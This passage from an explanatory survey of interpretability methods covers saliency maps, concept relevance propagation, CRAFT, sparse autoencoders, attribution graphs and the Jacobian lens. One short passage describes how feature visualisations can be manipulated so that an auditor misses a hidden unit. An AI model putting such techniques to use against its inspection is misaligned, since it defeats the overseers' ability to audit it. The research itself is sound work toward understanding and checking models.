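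All four measures improved with computing power in the smaller models, but some are weaker evidence than they appear. The share of 0.876 includes the unknown concepts, so a high share doesn't show that people can understand most of a prediction. In the example above, the share is 7.0/8.0, or 0.875, but the named concepts supply only 0.5 of the 8.0.

The detection error of 0.002 is also hard to interpret because it is averaged over some 33,000 concepts, almost all of which are absent from any given passage. The labelling model assigned about eight concepts per passage on held-out text. If that is typical, predicting the same small probability for every concept in every passage would give an error of about 0.0023.

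Madsen and colleagues say that dependence between the known and unknown parts was better than expected. It was better than the forecast from computing power, but much worse than the other forecast, which fitted the smaller models more closely. Dependence also rose sharply in the last third of the main training run.

The match between names and tokens is more encouraging. A language model rated how well each concept's name fit the tokens favoured by that concept's vector, and the average was 3.77 out of 5. Training did not directly reward this match. The result supports the association between vectors and names, but a concept's score could also carry other information. Unlike the leakage measures for bottleneck models, none of the four measures compares the information in a score with the information in its label.

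### Steering and the cost in performance

Each named concept has its own vector, so a user can try to steer the model by adding that vector to its activations. Madsen and colleagues adjust the strength for each concept. If a vector of length one raises the logit of the token it promotes most by 0.5, and the target is a rise of 5, they multiply the vector by 10. To suppress a concept, they also lower the logits of the tokens its vector promotes. They leave the other tokens alone because simply subtracting the vector would promote unrelated words, such as "problem" and "breakpoints" for a concept about publishing.

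Steering towards 72 concepts was tested near the end of the main training run. A language model scored each text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for quality.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Naming the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Adding the concept's vector | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |

Steering expressed the concepts slightly more strongly than prompting but produced much worse text. About a third of the concepts never became active at any steering strength. Madsen and colleagues attribute both problems to the model never having encountered steering during training, and they added a steering phase to the next stage. The early result shows that giving a concept its own vector in the model's computation isn't enough to make the model respond to it.

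On standard benchmarks, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size, which used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This comparison doesn't show how much the concepts themselves lower performance, because the models also differ in training text and design. For example, Steerling fills in masked tokens a block at a time, whereas most language models generate text from left to right.

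The smaller models provide a fairer comparison, since each pair differed mainly in whether it had the module. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the module worsens performance by a small amount that stays fixed as models grow. Its share of the parameters supports this, falling from about 89% in a model with 10 million parameters to 4% in Steerling-8B. The fitted curves are less certain. They put the lowest loss that models of Steerling's type could reach with the module at 1.94, but the 90% interval runs from about 0.14 to 2.47. Steerling's loss was 2.72, slightly worse than the forecast of 2.61. Comparing Steerling with a model of the same size, trained on the same text without the module, would measure the effect directly.

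## How does a concept visualisation differ from a saliency map?

A concept visualisation uses input regions, examples or generated images to show what a unit labelled "beak" actually detects and which part of a photograph it responds to, which the label alone doesn't show. It can look much like a saliency map, but a saliency map shows how much each region contributes to the class score, and doesn't necessarily show which concept was responsible. A region that strongly expresses a concept may contribute nothing to that score.

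### From gradients to heatmaps

The simplest saliency map is the gradient of a class's logit with respect to the input. If S(x) is the logit for input x, the map is

M(x) = ∂S(x)/∂x,

with one value for each number in the input. A pixel gets a large value if a slight change in its brightness would change the logit a lot. This isn't the same as how much the pixel contributed. For the linear model S = 3x₁ − x₂, the map is (3, −1) for every input, even one in which x₁ is zero. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives 3x₁ and −x₂, which do add up to the logit.

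The gradient can also be zero for an input that matters. Suppose S = min(x, 1) and x = 2. The gradient is zero because S is constant above x = 1, but reducing x to zero would lower S from 1 to 0. The integrated gradients method averages the gradient along the path from a baseline, here zero, to the input, and multiplies it by the difference between the input and the baseline. The gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so the result is 2 × 0.5 = 1.

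Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, moved the calculation from the pixels to the last convolutional layer, where units tend to detect parts of objects but still record position. If Aₖ(i, j) is the activation of unit k at position (i, j) and Z is the number of positions, the unit's weight for the class is

αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j),

summed over all positions, and the map is

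L(i, j) = max(0, Σ αₖ Aₖ(i, j)),

summed over all units. Taking the maximum removes regions that count against the class. The map is coarse, with only 14 × 14 squares for some networks, but it distinguishes between classes. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "tiger cat" covers only the cat, whereas an older method, guided backpropagation, gives almost the same picture for either animal.

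Selvaraju and colleagues also used the maps to locate objects, by drawing a box around the largest bright region. The class, the box or both were wrong for 56.5% of test images, compared with 61.1% when the boxes came from gradient maps. A map scores well on this test if it covers the object that people labelled. If a network recognised parrots by the branches they sit on, a faithful map would highlight the branch and score badly.

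### Testing the maps on scrambled networks

A saliency map can look convincing without depending on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests of this dependence. One replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back. The other trains a copy of the network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, then compares its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. A map that explains the network should change considerably in both tests.

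Randomising the network's layers changed the gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on its way back through the network, gave much the same picture however many layers were random. So did guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies that picture by the Grad-CAM map. Selvaraju and colleagues introduced this combination because the coarse Grad-CAM map couldn't show why the network chose "tiger cat" in particular, while the combined picture brings out stripes and pointed ears. That added detail comes from guided backpropagation, which failed the randomisation test, so it may not show what the network saw, even though it appears to. Adebayo and colleagues point out that an edge detector, which uses no trained network, produces strikingly similar pictures.

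For integrated gradients and for gradients multiplied by the input, the outcome depended on how the maps were compared. The outline of a bird remained visible after many layers had been randomised, but the rank correlation between the signed maps fell to zero almost immediately. To see how this can happen, suppose an image of a digit has four pixels, (0, 0, 1, 1), and the gradient is (0.5, −0.2, 0.8, 0.6) in the trained network and (−0.3, 0.4, −0.7, 0.5) in a random one. The products are (0, 0, 0.8, 0.6) and (0, 0, −0.7, 0.5). If the display ignores signs, both maps show the digit on an empty background, because the background pixels are zero and so their products are zero whatever the gradient is.

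Saliency maps can also change when they shouldn't. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* cites work in which a meaningless processing step, such as adding a constant to every pixel value, changed the maps significantly. For example, if a model computes S = 3x and the input is stored as x′ = x + 1 instead, the equivalent model is S = 3x′ − 3. When x = 0, the gradient times the input is 0 for the first model and 3 for the second, although both models output 0.

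*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results of the randomisation tests depend on the task, so guided backpropagation's earlier failure is not conclusive. The researchers made images with several objects, trained one network to recognise a shape and another to recognise a digit, and compared both with a random network. Guided backpropagation and ordinary gradients both passed, because their maps highlighted whichever object determined the label. An image with a single object leaves less room for two maps to differ, which may explain part of the original failure. But passing this version doesn't show that the fine detail in a guided backpropagation map is trustworthy, since the test only checks which object is highlighted.

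Researchers still use the randomisation test for newer designs. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to HiT, an image classifier, found little similarity between the maps before and after randomisation, and took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. That conclusion is too strong, because a map can depend on the weights without showing what drives the prediction. For example, a map of one unit's activation would normally change if the unit's weights were randomised, even if the unit had no effect on the output.

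### Asking about a concept instead of a class

A saliency map for "parrot" shows which parts of the photograph counted towards "parrot". A concept visualisation for "beak" shows what the network's version of a beak looks like and where it appears. Poeta and colleagues caution that the two look much alike when people named the concept in advance. They can also come from the same formula, because Selvaraju and colleagues allow the score S to be any differentiable activation in the network. Replacing the parrot logit with the output of a beak unit turns a class map into a concept map. Both maps might show the same red patch over the bird's head, but only the class map shows what counted towards "parrot".

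Suppose a layer has three units, "beak", "branch" and "sky", each active in a different part of the photograph. The parrot logit is the sum of each unit's activation times its weight for the parrot class.

| Unit | Activation | Class weight | Contribution to "parrot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| beak | 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| branch | 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| sky | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The class map shows the last column, with 2.0 at the beak, 1.6 at the branch and 0 in the sky. It accounts for the whole logit of 3.6 but doesn't label the concepts, so a reader has to guess whether the head is bright because of the beak, the eye or the colour of the face. The concept maps show the activations and are labelled by concept. However, the sky map is the brightest of the three, even though the sky adds nothing to the parrot logit. Only the product of weight and activation, calculated separately for each unit, links a place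 in the image to a concept and that concept's effect on the logit.

Different units often respond to the same place, which makes a map that doesn't name concepts even less informative. The class map is the same whether an eye unit contributes 1.5 at the bird's head and a beak unit 0.5, or the reverse. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, found that ordinary maps for a bird classifier almost always pointed to the head or upper body, whatever the species.

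### Following one concept back to the pixels

Their method, Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), keeps these contributions apart. It extends layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the logit and divides it among the units of each earlier layer until it reaches the pixels. If unit j has relevance Rⱼ, and unit i sends it the activation aᵢ multiplied by the weight wᵢⱼ, then i receives

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σ aᵢwᵢⱼ) Rⱼ,

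where the sum runs over all the units that feed j. Each unit adds up what it receives from the layer above, so the total stays the same from layer to layer.

CRP adds a filter at a chosen layer, setting the relevance of every channel to zero except those the analyst has selected. It then passes the remaining relevance back towards the pixels. In the parrot example, the ordinary method passes on 3.6, while CRP with "beak" selected passes on 2.0. If 1.5 of the beak unit's activation comes from a curved edge and 0.5 from a dark patch, the edge's pixels receive 1.5 and the patch's pixels receive 0.5. The values in the beak map sum to 2.0, so the beak accounts for 56% of the logit. The map for "sky" is blank because the sky unit has no relevance.

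As with Steerling's split logits, parts that add up exactly don't prove that the split reflects how the network works. The formula can also produce extreme values when contributions nearly cancel. If two inputs send 3.0 and −2.9 to a unit with a relevance of 1, their shares are 30 and −29. CoReX, the method that learns rules about teapots and vases, builds on CRP and uses a variant of the formula that Finzel and colleagues say reduces noise. Adebayo and colleagues report that for some networks, one version of relevance propagation is equivalent to multiplying the input by its gradient, so the outline of the input could appear here too.

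Achtibat and colleagues illustrate CRP with a photograph of a northern flicker, a spotted woodpecker. The ordinary saliency map is brightest at the head, around a black eye and a red stripe. CRP separates a "red spot" channel and a "black eyes" channel at the head from two "dots" channels on the body, and shows that the dotted texture contributes most. The researchers chose these names after looking at example images, so a name could misdescribe its channel even if the channel's contribution is correct.

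They also changed how example images are chosen. Relevance maximisation shows the images in which a channel contributes most to a particular class, whereas the usual method shows the images that activate the channel most. In one network, several channels responded to a watermark on a photograph of a safe. The most activating images suggested that these channels detect white strokes, while the most relevant images showed white strokes in written characters. The researchers then searched for other classes that relied on one of these channels and found similar watermarks on pictures of whistles, mops, screws and can openers. The same channel also helped the network recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web, so removing it could harm legitimate predictions. When the researchers set the 20 most relevant channels to zero for the photograph of the safe, they found that these channels had helped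 the prediction but not decided it.

Activation maps alone don't show how a network uses concepts to tell classes apart, as four channels in a later layer illustrate. All four responded to buttons or keys, and their activation maps for a given photograph were partly alike. For the class "remote control", however, the two channels for round buttons had positive relevance and the channel for keyboard keys had negative relevance. For "laptop", the signs were almost reversed. The fourth channel had little relevance to either class but a lot to "typewriter keyboard". An analyst who looked only at activations might have merged all four into one "button" concept.

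Examples chosen by relevance have a drawback too, because they depend on the class. Someone who saw only the examples for "safe" might name the channel "writing" and never learn that it also responds to whiskers.

### Splitting activations into concepts

CRP normally treats each channel as one concept, although many concepts are spread over several units. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, look for combinations of units instead. They collect the images that a network assigns to a class, including those it gets wrong, cut random crops from them and record each unit's average activation for each crop. This gives a table A with one row per crop and one column per unit. The method then finds two smaller tables such that

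A ≈ UWᵀ,

with no negative numbers in either. Each column of W describes a concept as a pattern across the units, and each row of U records how strongly the concepts appear in one crop.

For example, suppose the pattern for "beak" is (2, 1, 0) and the pattern for "branch" is (0, 1, 2). A crop with activations (4, 3, 2) is twice the beak pattern plus once the branch pattern. ACE, the earlier method that clusters pieces of images, would have to put this crop in one group or the other. ACE also fills the space around each piece with a constant colour, which can affect the activations. CRAFT avoids this by using rectangular crops, which modern networks are often trained on. However, the split into U and W is generally not unique, so a different pair of tables might describe the same activations equally well.

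To measure a concept's importance, CRAFT multiplies the strength of each concept by a random number Mᵢ between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and records the output Y. The total Sobol index of concept i is

Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all the other M's)] / Var(Y).

The index for concept i is the share of the output's variance that would remain, on average, if every other concept were fixed. In the parrot example, Y = 2.0·M₁ + 1.6·M₂ + 0·M₃, so the indices are 4/6.56 = 0.61 for the beak, 0.39 for the branch and 0 for the sky. If two concepts matter only together, as in Y = M₁M₂, each has an index of 0.57. These add up to more than one because both include the interaction.

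The index can't show the direction of an effect. A beak with a class weight of −1.0 would also score 0.61, although it would count against "parrot". Fel and colleagues tested the index by removing or adding the most important concepts and measuring how the class score changed. On more than 100,000 images, ranking concepts by their Sobol indices produced a steeper change than ranking them by TCAV scores. The test is somewhat biased towards the index, because the index is also calculated by weakening concepts in the same rebuilt activations.

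CRAFT's last step is to find each concept in the photograph. It calculates how a concept's strength would change if the activations changed slightly, then uses an ordinary saliency method, such as Grad-CAM, to trace this back to the pixels. A CRAFT heatmap is therefore a saliency map for a concept's strength instead of a class's logit. It shows where the concept is, and the Sobol index beside it measures the concept's effect on the class.

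In one example from the CRAFT paper, a network classified a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. An ordinary heatmap showed where the important pixels were but didn't explain the mistake. CRAFT found that the two most influential concepts were what the researchers describe as "dirt" and "ski pants". Pictures of shovels often contain dirt or people in winter clothes clearing snow, which makes the error understandable. A stronger test of this explanation would be to change the trousers or the ground in the photograph and check whether the network still predicts "shovel".

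When a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops that express it most and repeats the factorisation on an earlier layer, which yields sub-concepts. Fel and colleagues asked people to find the odd one out among five crops, where the intruder showed a different concept from the same class. Machine-learning experts succeeded 70% of the time with concepts and 75% with sub-concepts, a difference that could be due to chance. Other participants succeeded 61% and 67% of the time, a statistically significant difference. Guessing would give 20%, so both concepts and sub-concepts were fairly coherent.

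### Examples, optimised images and prototypes

Many concept visualisations are not heatmaps. The simplest of these is a row of real images, or crops, that express the concept most strongly. The images are easy to look at, but they may share something irrelevant, such as cardboard boxes when the concept is "cat", and they leave out examples that express the concept less strongly.

An optimised image is meant to isolate what activates a unit. The procedure starts with a random image, then repeatedly calculates the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the pixels and moves the pixels a small step in that direction. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* did this for concept vectors and produced recognisable patterns for knitted textures, corgis and Siberian huskies. The technique can also reveal an unwanted association, as when an image optimised for "dumbbell" showed an arm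 holding one. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) shows real crops for CRAFT's concepts next to optimised images for comparison.

This comparison matters because optimisation can produce images unlike any the network normally receives. Suppose a unit's activation reaches 5 for beaks in real photographs but 50 for a pattern of coloured noise that no photograph contains. The optimised image will show the noise, even though the unit works as a beak detector in practice. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built circuits that exploit this to make optimised images show arbitrary patterns unrelated to the network's behaviour on natural images. They also found that ordinary networks process optimised images very differently from natural ones. Bareeva and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, showed that someone can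 steer the optimisation towards a chosen picture without changing the network's architecture or greatly reducing its accuracy. An auditor who relies on optimised images alone could therefore miss a unit that a developer wanted to hide.

A prototype network avoids one weakness of these pictures, because it uses the comparison it displays to make its prediction. In the best-known design, from *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019), the network compares patches of a photograph with prototypes taken from training images. If a patch has a similarity of 3 to a hooked-beak prototype with a weight of 1 for "parrot", the match adds 3 to the parrot logit.

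However, the network measures similarity between activations, while a person judges it by eye. The score in such a model is exact, but the picture can give the wrong idea of what produced it. For example, if the activations record colour but not shape, a green wing may match a prototype that shows a green head, and a reader would assume that the network had compared heads. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021), Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues found that barely visible changes to a photograph could make a head prototype match a bird's belly. In *HIVE* (2022), Kim, Meister and colleagues asked people to rate how similar the matched patches were, and their ratings often disagreed with the network's.

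### What people learn from the pictures

Whether a visualisation explains anything to a reader has to be tested, because a few good examples can't settle it. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* tested saliency maps with 50 crowdworkers, using the networks that could classify zebras, cabs and cucumbers by the object or by a written caption. Each worker saw two kinds of map for a single network and rated how important the object and the caption were to it. Workers correctly rated which mattered more 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. This is good evidence against those two kinds of map in this setting. It doesn't show that people would have done better with concepts, because the workers didn't judge the same networks from TCAV scores.

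Achtibat and colleagues compared the two kinds of explanation directly. They trained two classifiers, one of which had learned to use a thick black border around the image, and asked crowdworkers whether the border had influenced a prediction. Each group of 25 people saw one kind of explanation. People shown CRP maps and examples recognised the border's influence in 89.1% of the cases where it existed and ruled it out in 72.6% of the others. Those shown Grad-CAM, the best of the four saliency methods, scored 74.9% and 52.6%. The integrated gradients group scored 53.7% and 49.7%, which is close to guessing, but was the most confident of all the groups.

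The participants knew which artefact to look for, which made their task easier than discovering an unknown one. Even with CRP, they blamed the border in more than a quarter of the cases where it had no influence. They rated CRP's explanations the least clear, perhaps because there was more to take in, and rated the fine-grained maps, including those from integrated gradients, the clearest. Asking people which explanation they find clear is therefore a poor way to choose one.

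A more demanding measure is whether an explanation helps people predict what a network will do with new images. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 1,150 participants and found that the value of saliency maps varied widely between three scenarios. Fel and colleagues later used the same procedure to test concepts. Participants studied images with the network's predictions and an explanation, then predicted its answers for new images. The table gives the average accuracy over three sessions, calculated from the published results.

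| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Red fox or kit fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Gradient map | 66% | 85% | 60% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |
| ACE | 71% | 79% | 47% |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 85% | 85% | 53% |
| CRAFT, concepts and heatmaps | 94% | 86% | 52% |

In the first scenario, participants could discover a bias in the classifier. CRAFT's concepts alone were slightly more useful than Grad-CAM, and adding heatmaps raised accuracy by another 10 points. This is the best evidence in the table that showing people both what a concept is and where it appears helps them more than showing only one.

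The second scenario involved leaves that are hard for untrained people to classify. CRAFT helped, but it did only about one point better than a gradient map, which is one of the simplest explanations. Any claim that concepts are better than saliency maps in this scenario rests on that difference.

In the third scenario, participants had to understand a network's complicated mistakes on foxes. People who saw CRAFT's concepts and heatmaps predicted the network's answers less accurately than people who saw no explanation, and ACE's group did even worse. None of the saliency maps clearly helped either. This may be because the two kinds of fox share most of their visible parts, so a concept such as an ear or a patch of fur doesn't show what determines the network's answer. The benchmark and CRAFT share several authors, who deserve credit for reporting this failure, but an independent test would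 still be useful.

Researchers can also test people on single units. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues showed participants either real images that strongly activated a unit or images optimised to do so. Participants then chose which of two new images would activate the unit more. They were right 92% of the time with real images and 82% with optimised ones, compared with 50% for guessing, so the optimised images were informative, but less so than the real ones.

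In the human study for CoReX, four people with experience of identifying birds ranked heatmaps, verbal rules, a combination of the two, and official species descriptions by how useful they found them. They favoured the combination over heatmaps or rules alone. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is random, was 0.70 for sparrows but only 0.18 for blackbirds, so the result for blackbirds is weak. The official descriptions also ranked highly, although they contain no information about the classifier. An explanation can therefore seem useful to an expert because it describes the bird well, whether or not it describes the network.

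## How are these links made in large language models?

The image classifiers in most of these studies assign each image to a class from a fixed list. A language model selects the next token from its whole vocabulary at each position in the text, so every token in the vocabulary is in effect a class. Language models also have far more units than an analyst can label by hand. GPT-2 XL, which is small by current standards, has 307,200 neurons. At five minutes per neuron, one person would need about 13 years of full-time work to label them all.

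Many of those neurons also respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation, superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026, *Steering LLMs?*). Steerling-8B has named concepts built in to avoid this problem. For ordinary language models, researchers have automated the labelling and looked for better units than neurons.

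### Labels written by another model

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to label GPT-2's neurons. An explainer model receives passages with the neuron's activation beside each token and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to. A simulator model then uses the description to predict the activation for each token in a passage without the activations. The label scores well if the predictions rise and fall with the real activations.

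Suppose a neuron's activations on "the pitcher threw the ball" are 0, 9, 4, 0 and 8. From the label "baseball", the simulator might predict 0, 10, 5, 0 and 9, which have a correlation of almost 1 with the real values. From the label "containers", it might predict 10 for "pitcher" and 0 for everything else. The correlation is still 0.63, so a wrong label can score fairly well on a badly chosen passage.

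OpenAI released GPT-4's labels for all 307,200 neurons. Just over 1,000 labels, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. The labels were also worse than ones written by humans, though they improved when GPT-4 was made to generate counterexamples and revise its descriptions.

A high score didn't guarantee a correct label either. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether a neuron responded to all and only the texts that referred to its labelled concept, and whether changing the neuron affected how the model used that concept. Even the labels with the highest scores had high error rates, and changing their neurons had little or no effect on the model's use of the concept.

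One reason is that these labels describe only the neuron's input. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron might make a capital letter more likely in the next word, or it might help count sentences. The label "full stops" would fit either case. Researchers can also label a unit by its output, using the tokens whose logits it raises most. The full-stop neuron might then get the label "words with a capital letter". In 2025, Arad and colleagues introduced an output score to help select units that can steer the text. Jørgensen and Hansen use this score alongside labels based on inputs.

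### Building new units with a sparse autoencoder

Better labels can't make a neuron respond to only one concept. A sparse autoencoder therefore replaces a layer's neurons, for the purposes of analysis, with a much larger set of units called features. It is a small separate network that learns to rebuild the layer's activations from as few features as possible. In the form that Jørgensen and Hansen use, it works as follows:

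1. The encoder turns the activations x into feature activations, z = σ(xW₁ + b₁). The function σ sets a feature to zero unless it exceeds a threshold, which the autoencoder learns.
2. The decoder rebuilds the activations from the features, x̂ = zW₂ + b₂. Each row of W₂ is the direction that one feature adds.
3. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀, where the first term is the reconstruction error, ‖z‖₀ is the number of active features, and λ sets the price of each.

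For example, suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three concepts: baseball as (1, 0), law as (0, 1) and cooking as (0.6, 0.8). Each neuron responds to cooking and one other concept. On one token the activations are (1.2, 1.7). The autoencoder could rebuild them exactly with 1.2 of baseball and 1.7 of law, or approximately with 2 of cooking, which gives (1.2, 1.6). With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.20 for the exact version and 0.01 + 0.10 = 0.11 for the approximate one, so training favours cooking.

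This answer would be wrong for a text about a baseball lawsuit, so the method relies on such combinations being rare. The list of features is also neither complete nor unique. Jørgensen and Hansen cite work by Paulo and Belrose showing that autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different features.

The largest autoencoders in Jørgensen and Hansen's experiments have about 131,000 features for a single layer, and typically 10 or 11 of these are active on a token. Labelling so many features requires a cheap method. EleutherAI, a research group, estimates that its pipeline could label 1.5 million features of GPT-2 for $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

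### The three links for one feature

The label "cooking" is the node-concept association, but it links the concept to a feature instead of a unit. As with a neuron, the label may be too narrow or too broad.

For the class-concept relation, the classes are tokens. Suppose the example layer is the last one, and the weights for the token "oven" are (1, 2). One unit of the cooking feature adds 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2 to that token's logit, so an activation of 2 adds 4.4. In an earlier layer, this calculation gives only the feature's direct effect on the logit, because later layers can strengthen, weaken or redirect that effect.

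An analyst can measure the full effect by changing the feature and running the rest of the model. To avoid changing anything else, the analyst first records what the autoencoder failed to rebuild, here (1.2, 1.7) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0, 0.1). Raising "cooking" from 2 to 5 gives (3, 4), and adding the missing part back gives (3, 4.1). If the model then writes about recipes, its output is sensitive to this direction, but this is not evidence of input dependence.

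The concept visualisation is a set of passages in which darker shading marks the tokens where the feature is more active. A darkly shaded token may have had no effect on the output, as with a highlighted region in a heatmap of a beak unit.

### From Dallas to Austin

An attribution graph shows how features connect the input to one output token. Its nodes are the features active on a single prompt, and its links are estimates of how much each feature contributed to later ones. These estimates use a linear approximation that holds only for that prompt.

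In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for "capital" activate others that promote the names of capitals. Together these raise the logit of "Austin". Another path runs from the Dallas features to "Austin" without passing through the Texas features.

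To test the graph, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used an intermediate step that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. But the researchers say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are drawn from these successes. Even in the successful cases, the graph contains error terms for activity the features don't reconstruct, and it doesn't explain why the model's attention moved information from one token to another.

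### Do simpler methods work better?

If features capture what a model represents, they should help people detect concepts and steer the model's output. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both uses on two sizes of Gemma 2, an open language model, with 500 concepts taken from existing feature labels. For detection, each method had to distinguish passages that contained a concept from passages that didn't. For steering, it had to make the model include the concept while following an unrelated instruction.

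A language model gave each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a fluent answer that omits the concept scores zero. The table shows averages over two layers of each model.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
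| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The difference of means, the simplest way to make a concept activation vector, beat the autoencoder at both detection and steering. The linear probe was excellent at detection but worse than the autoencoder at steering, which is another example of the gap between readability and sensitivity.

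Poor labels explain most of the autoencoder's weakness at detection. When the researchers ignored the labels and used examples to choose the best feature for each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. Steering didn't improve, so the labels can't be the only problem. The detection task was rather easy, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

Jørgensen and Hansen reply that the benchmark used badly chosen features. They replaced the automatic labels with tags people gave to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For each feature, they calculated the share of a post's tokens on which it was active and checked how well this predicted each tag. Their matching score heavily penalises features that respond to posts without the tag. A feature that responds to 90% of baseball posts and 1% of other posts scores 0.15, while one that responds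 to 60% and 0.1% scores 0.46.

They kept at most the 50 best matches for each site and tuned the steering strength for each feature. On several sites, steering came close to the LoRA result from *AxBench* but stayed behind prompting. Filtering by the output score made only a modest difference, so features selected mainly by what activates them could often steer the model too.

This strengthens the case for some features, but it doesn't reverse the benchmark's result. *AxBench* tests whether a method can handle a given list of concepts, while Jørgensen and Hansen chose concepts for which they had found good features. Their labels were also easier. Prompting scored higher on them too, and LoRA might have, but its score comes from the original concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as controlled damage to a model and see its main value in testing labels.

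In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on language models with random weights and found that automatic labels for the features scored about as well as they do for trained models. Even a random network passes on information about the words it receives, so a feature can respond specifically to one word. The result undermines label scores as evidence of what a model has learnt, but it doesn't affect the evidence from interventions, such as the one that changed a model's answer from Austin to Sacramento.

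Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested probes for detecting harmful intent in users' requests, and found that ordinary linear probes generalised better to new kinds of request than probes built on autoencoder features. Training the autoencoder on conversations closed about half the gap. The researchers made autoencoders a lower priority but still found them useful for spotting faults in datasets. Using the two methods for different tasks seems reasonable, because a direct probe takes fewer resources and usually works better when analysts already know the concept and have examples, whereas features can reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for.

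### Directions named after words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic proposed another way to find named directions, called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each token in the vocabulary, it finds the direction in a layer that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. It doesn't need a trained autoencoder or written labels.

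Let h(t) be the activations in the chosen layer at position t, and h*(t′) those in the final layer at the same or a later position t′. The lens uses the average

J = E[∂h*(t′)/∂h(t)],

taken over positions and 1,000 passages. Multiplying J by the activations estimates their effect on the final layer, and the model's usual last step turns this into a score for every token. An older method, the logit lens, skips J and applies the last step directly, which works less well in earlier layers because their activations have a different format.

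For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the activations, so that amounts of 5 and 1 would become 1 and 5, and left everything at right angles to both directions unchanged. The answer changed from 8 to 6.

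Across 50 prompts with a hidden intermediate step, such swaps produced the intended answer in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept worked in earlier layers than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model computed the intermediate step first. This makes it less likely that the swaps worked only because the "spider" direction contains some of the direction for "8".

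The lens directions account for no more than 10% of the variance in a layer's activations but have an outsized effect on this kind of reasoning. The researchers averaged activations to make a vector for each hidden concept, then split it into a part the lens could express and a remainder. Swapping the lens part changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder, which held most of the variance, did so in 28%, and this fell to 6% when the researchers held the relevant lens directions fixed.

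In another experiment, the effect of one concept depended on the task. Given a passage in Spanish, the lens showed "Spanish" whether the model was asked to name the language, name an author who wrote in it, continue the passage or spot a sentence in another language. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the language the model named and changed the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. The model still continued the passage in Spanish, however, and still detected a French sentence inserted in it. An analyst could not have told from the readout alone whether the answer depended on "Spanish".

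### How far to trust the new lens

The researchers acknowledge that the lens can identify only concepts that fit in one token. "Prompt injection", for example, appears as two separate words. The lens also produces an unordered list, so a reader who sees "spider", "legs" and "eight" can't tell how the model relates them. Some readouts make no sense to a reader. Barez and colleagues add that the lens works best within a certain range of layers.

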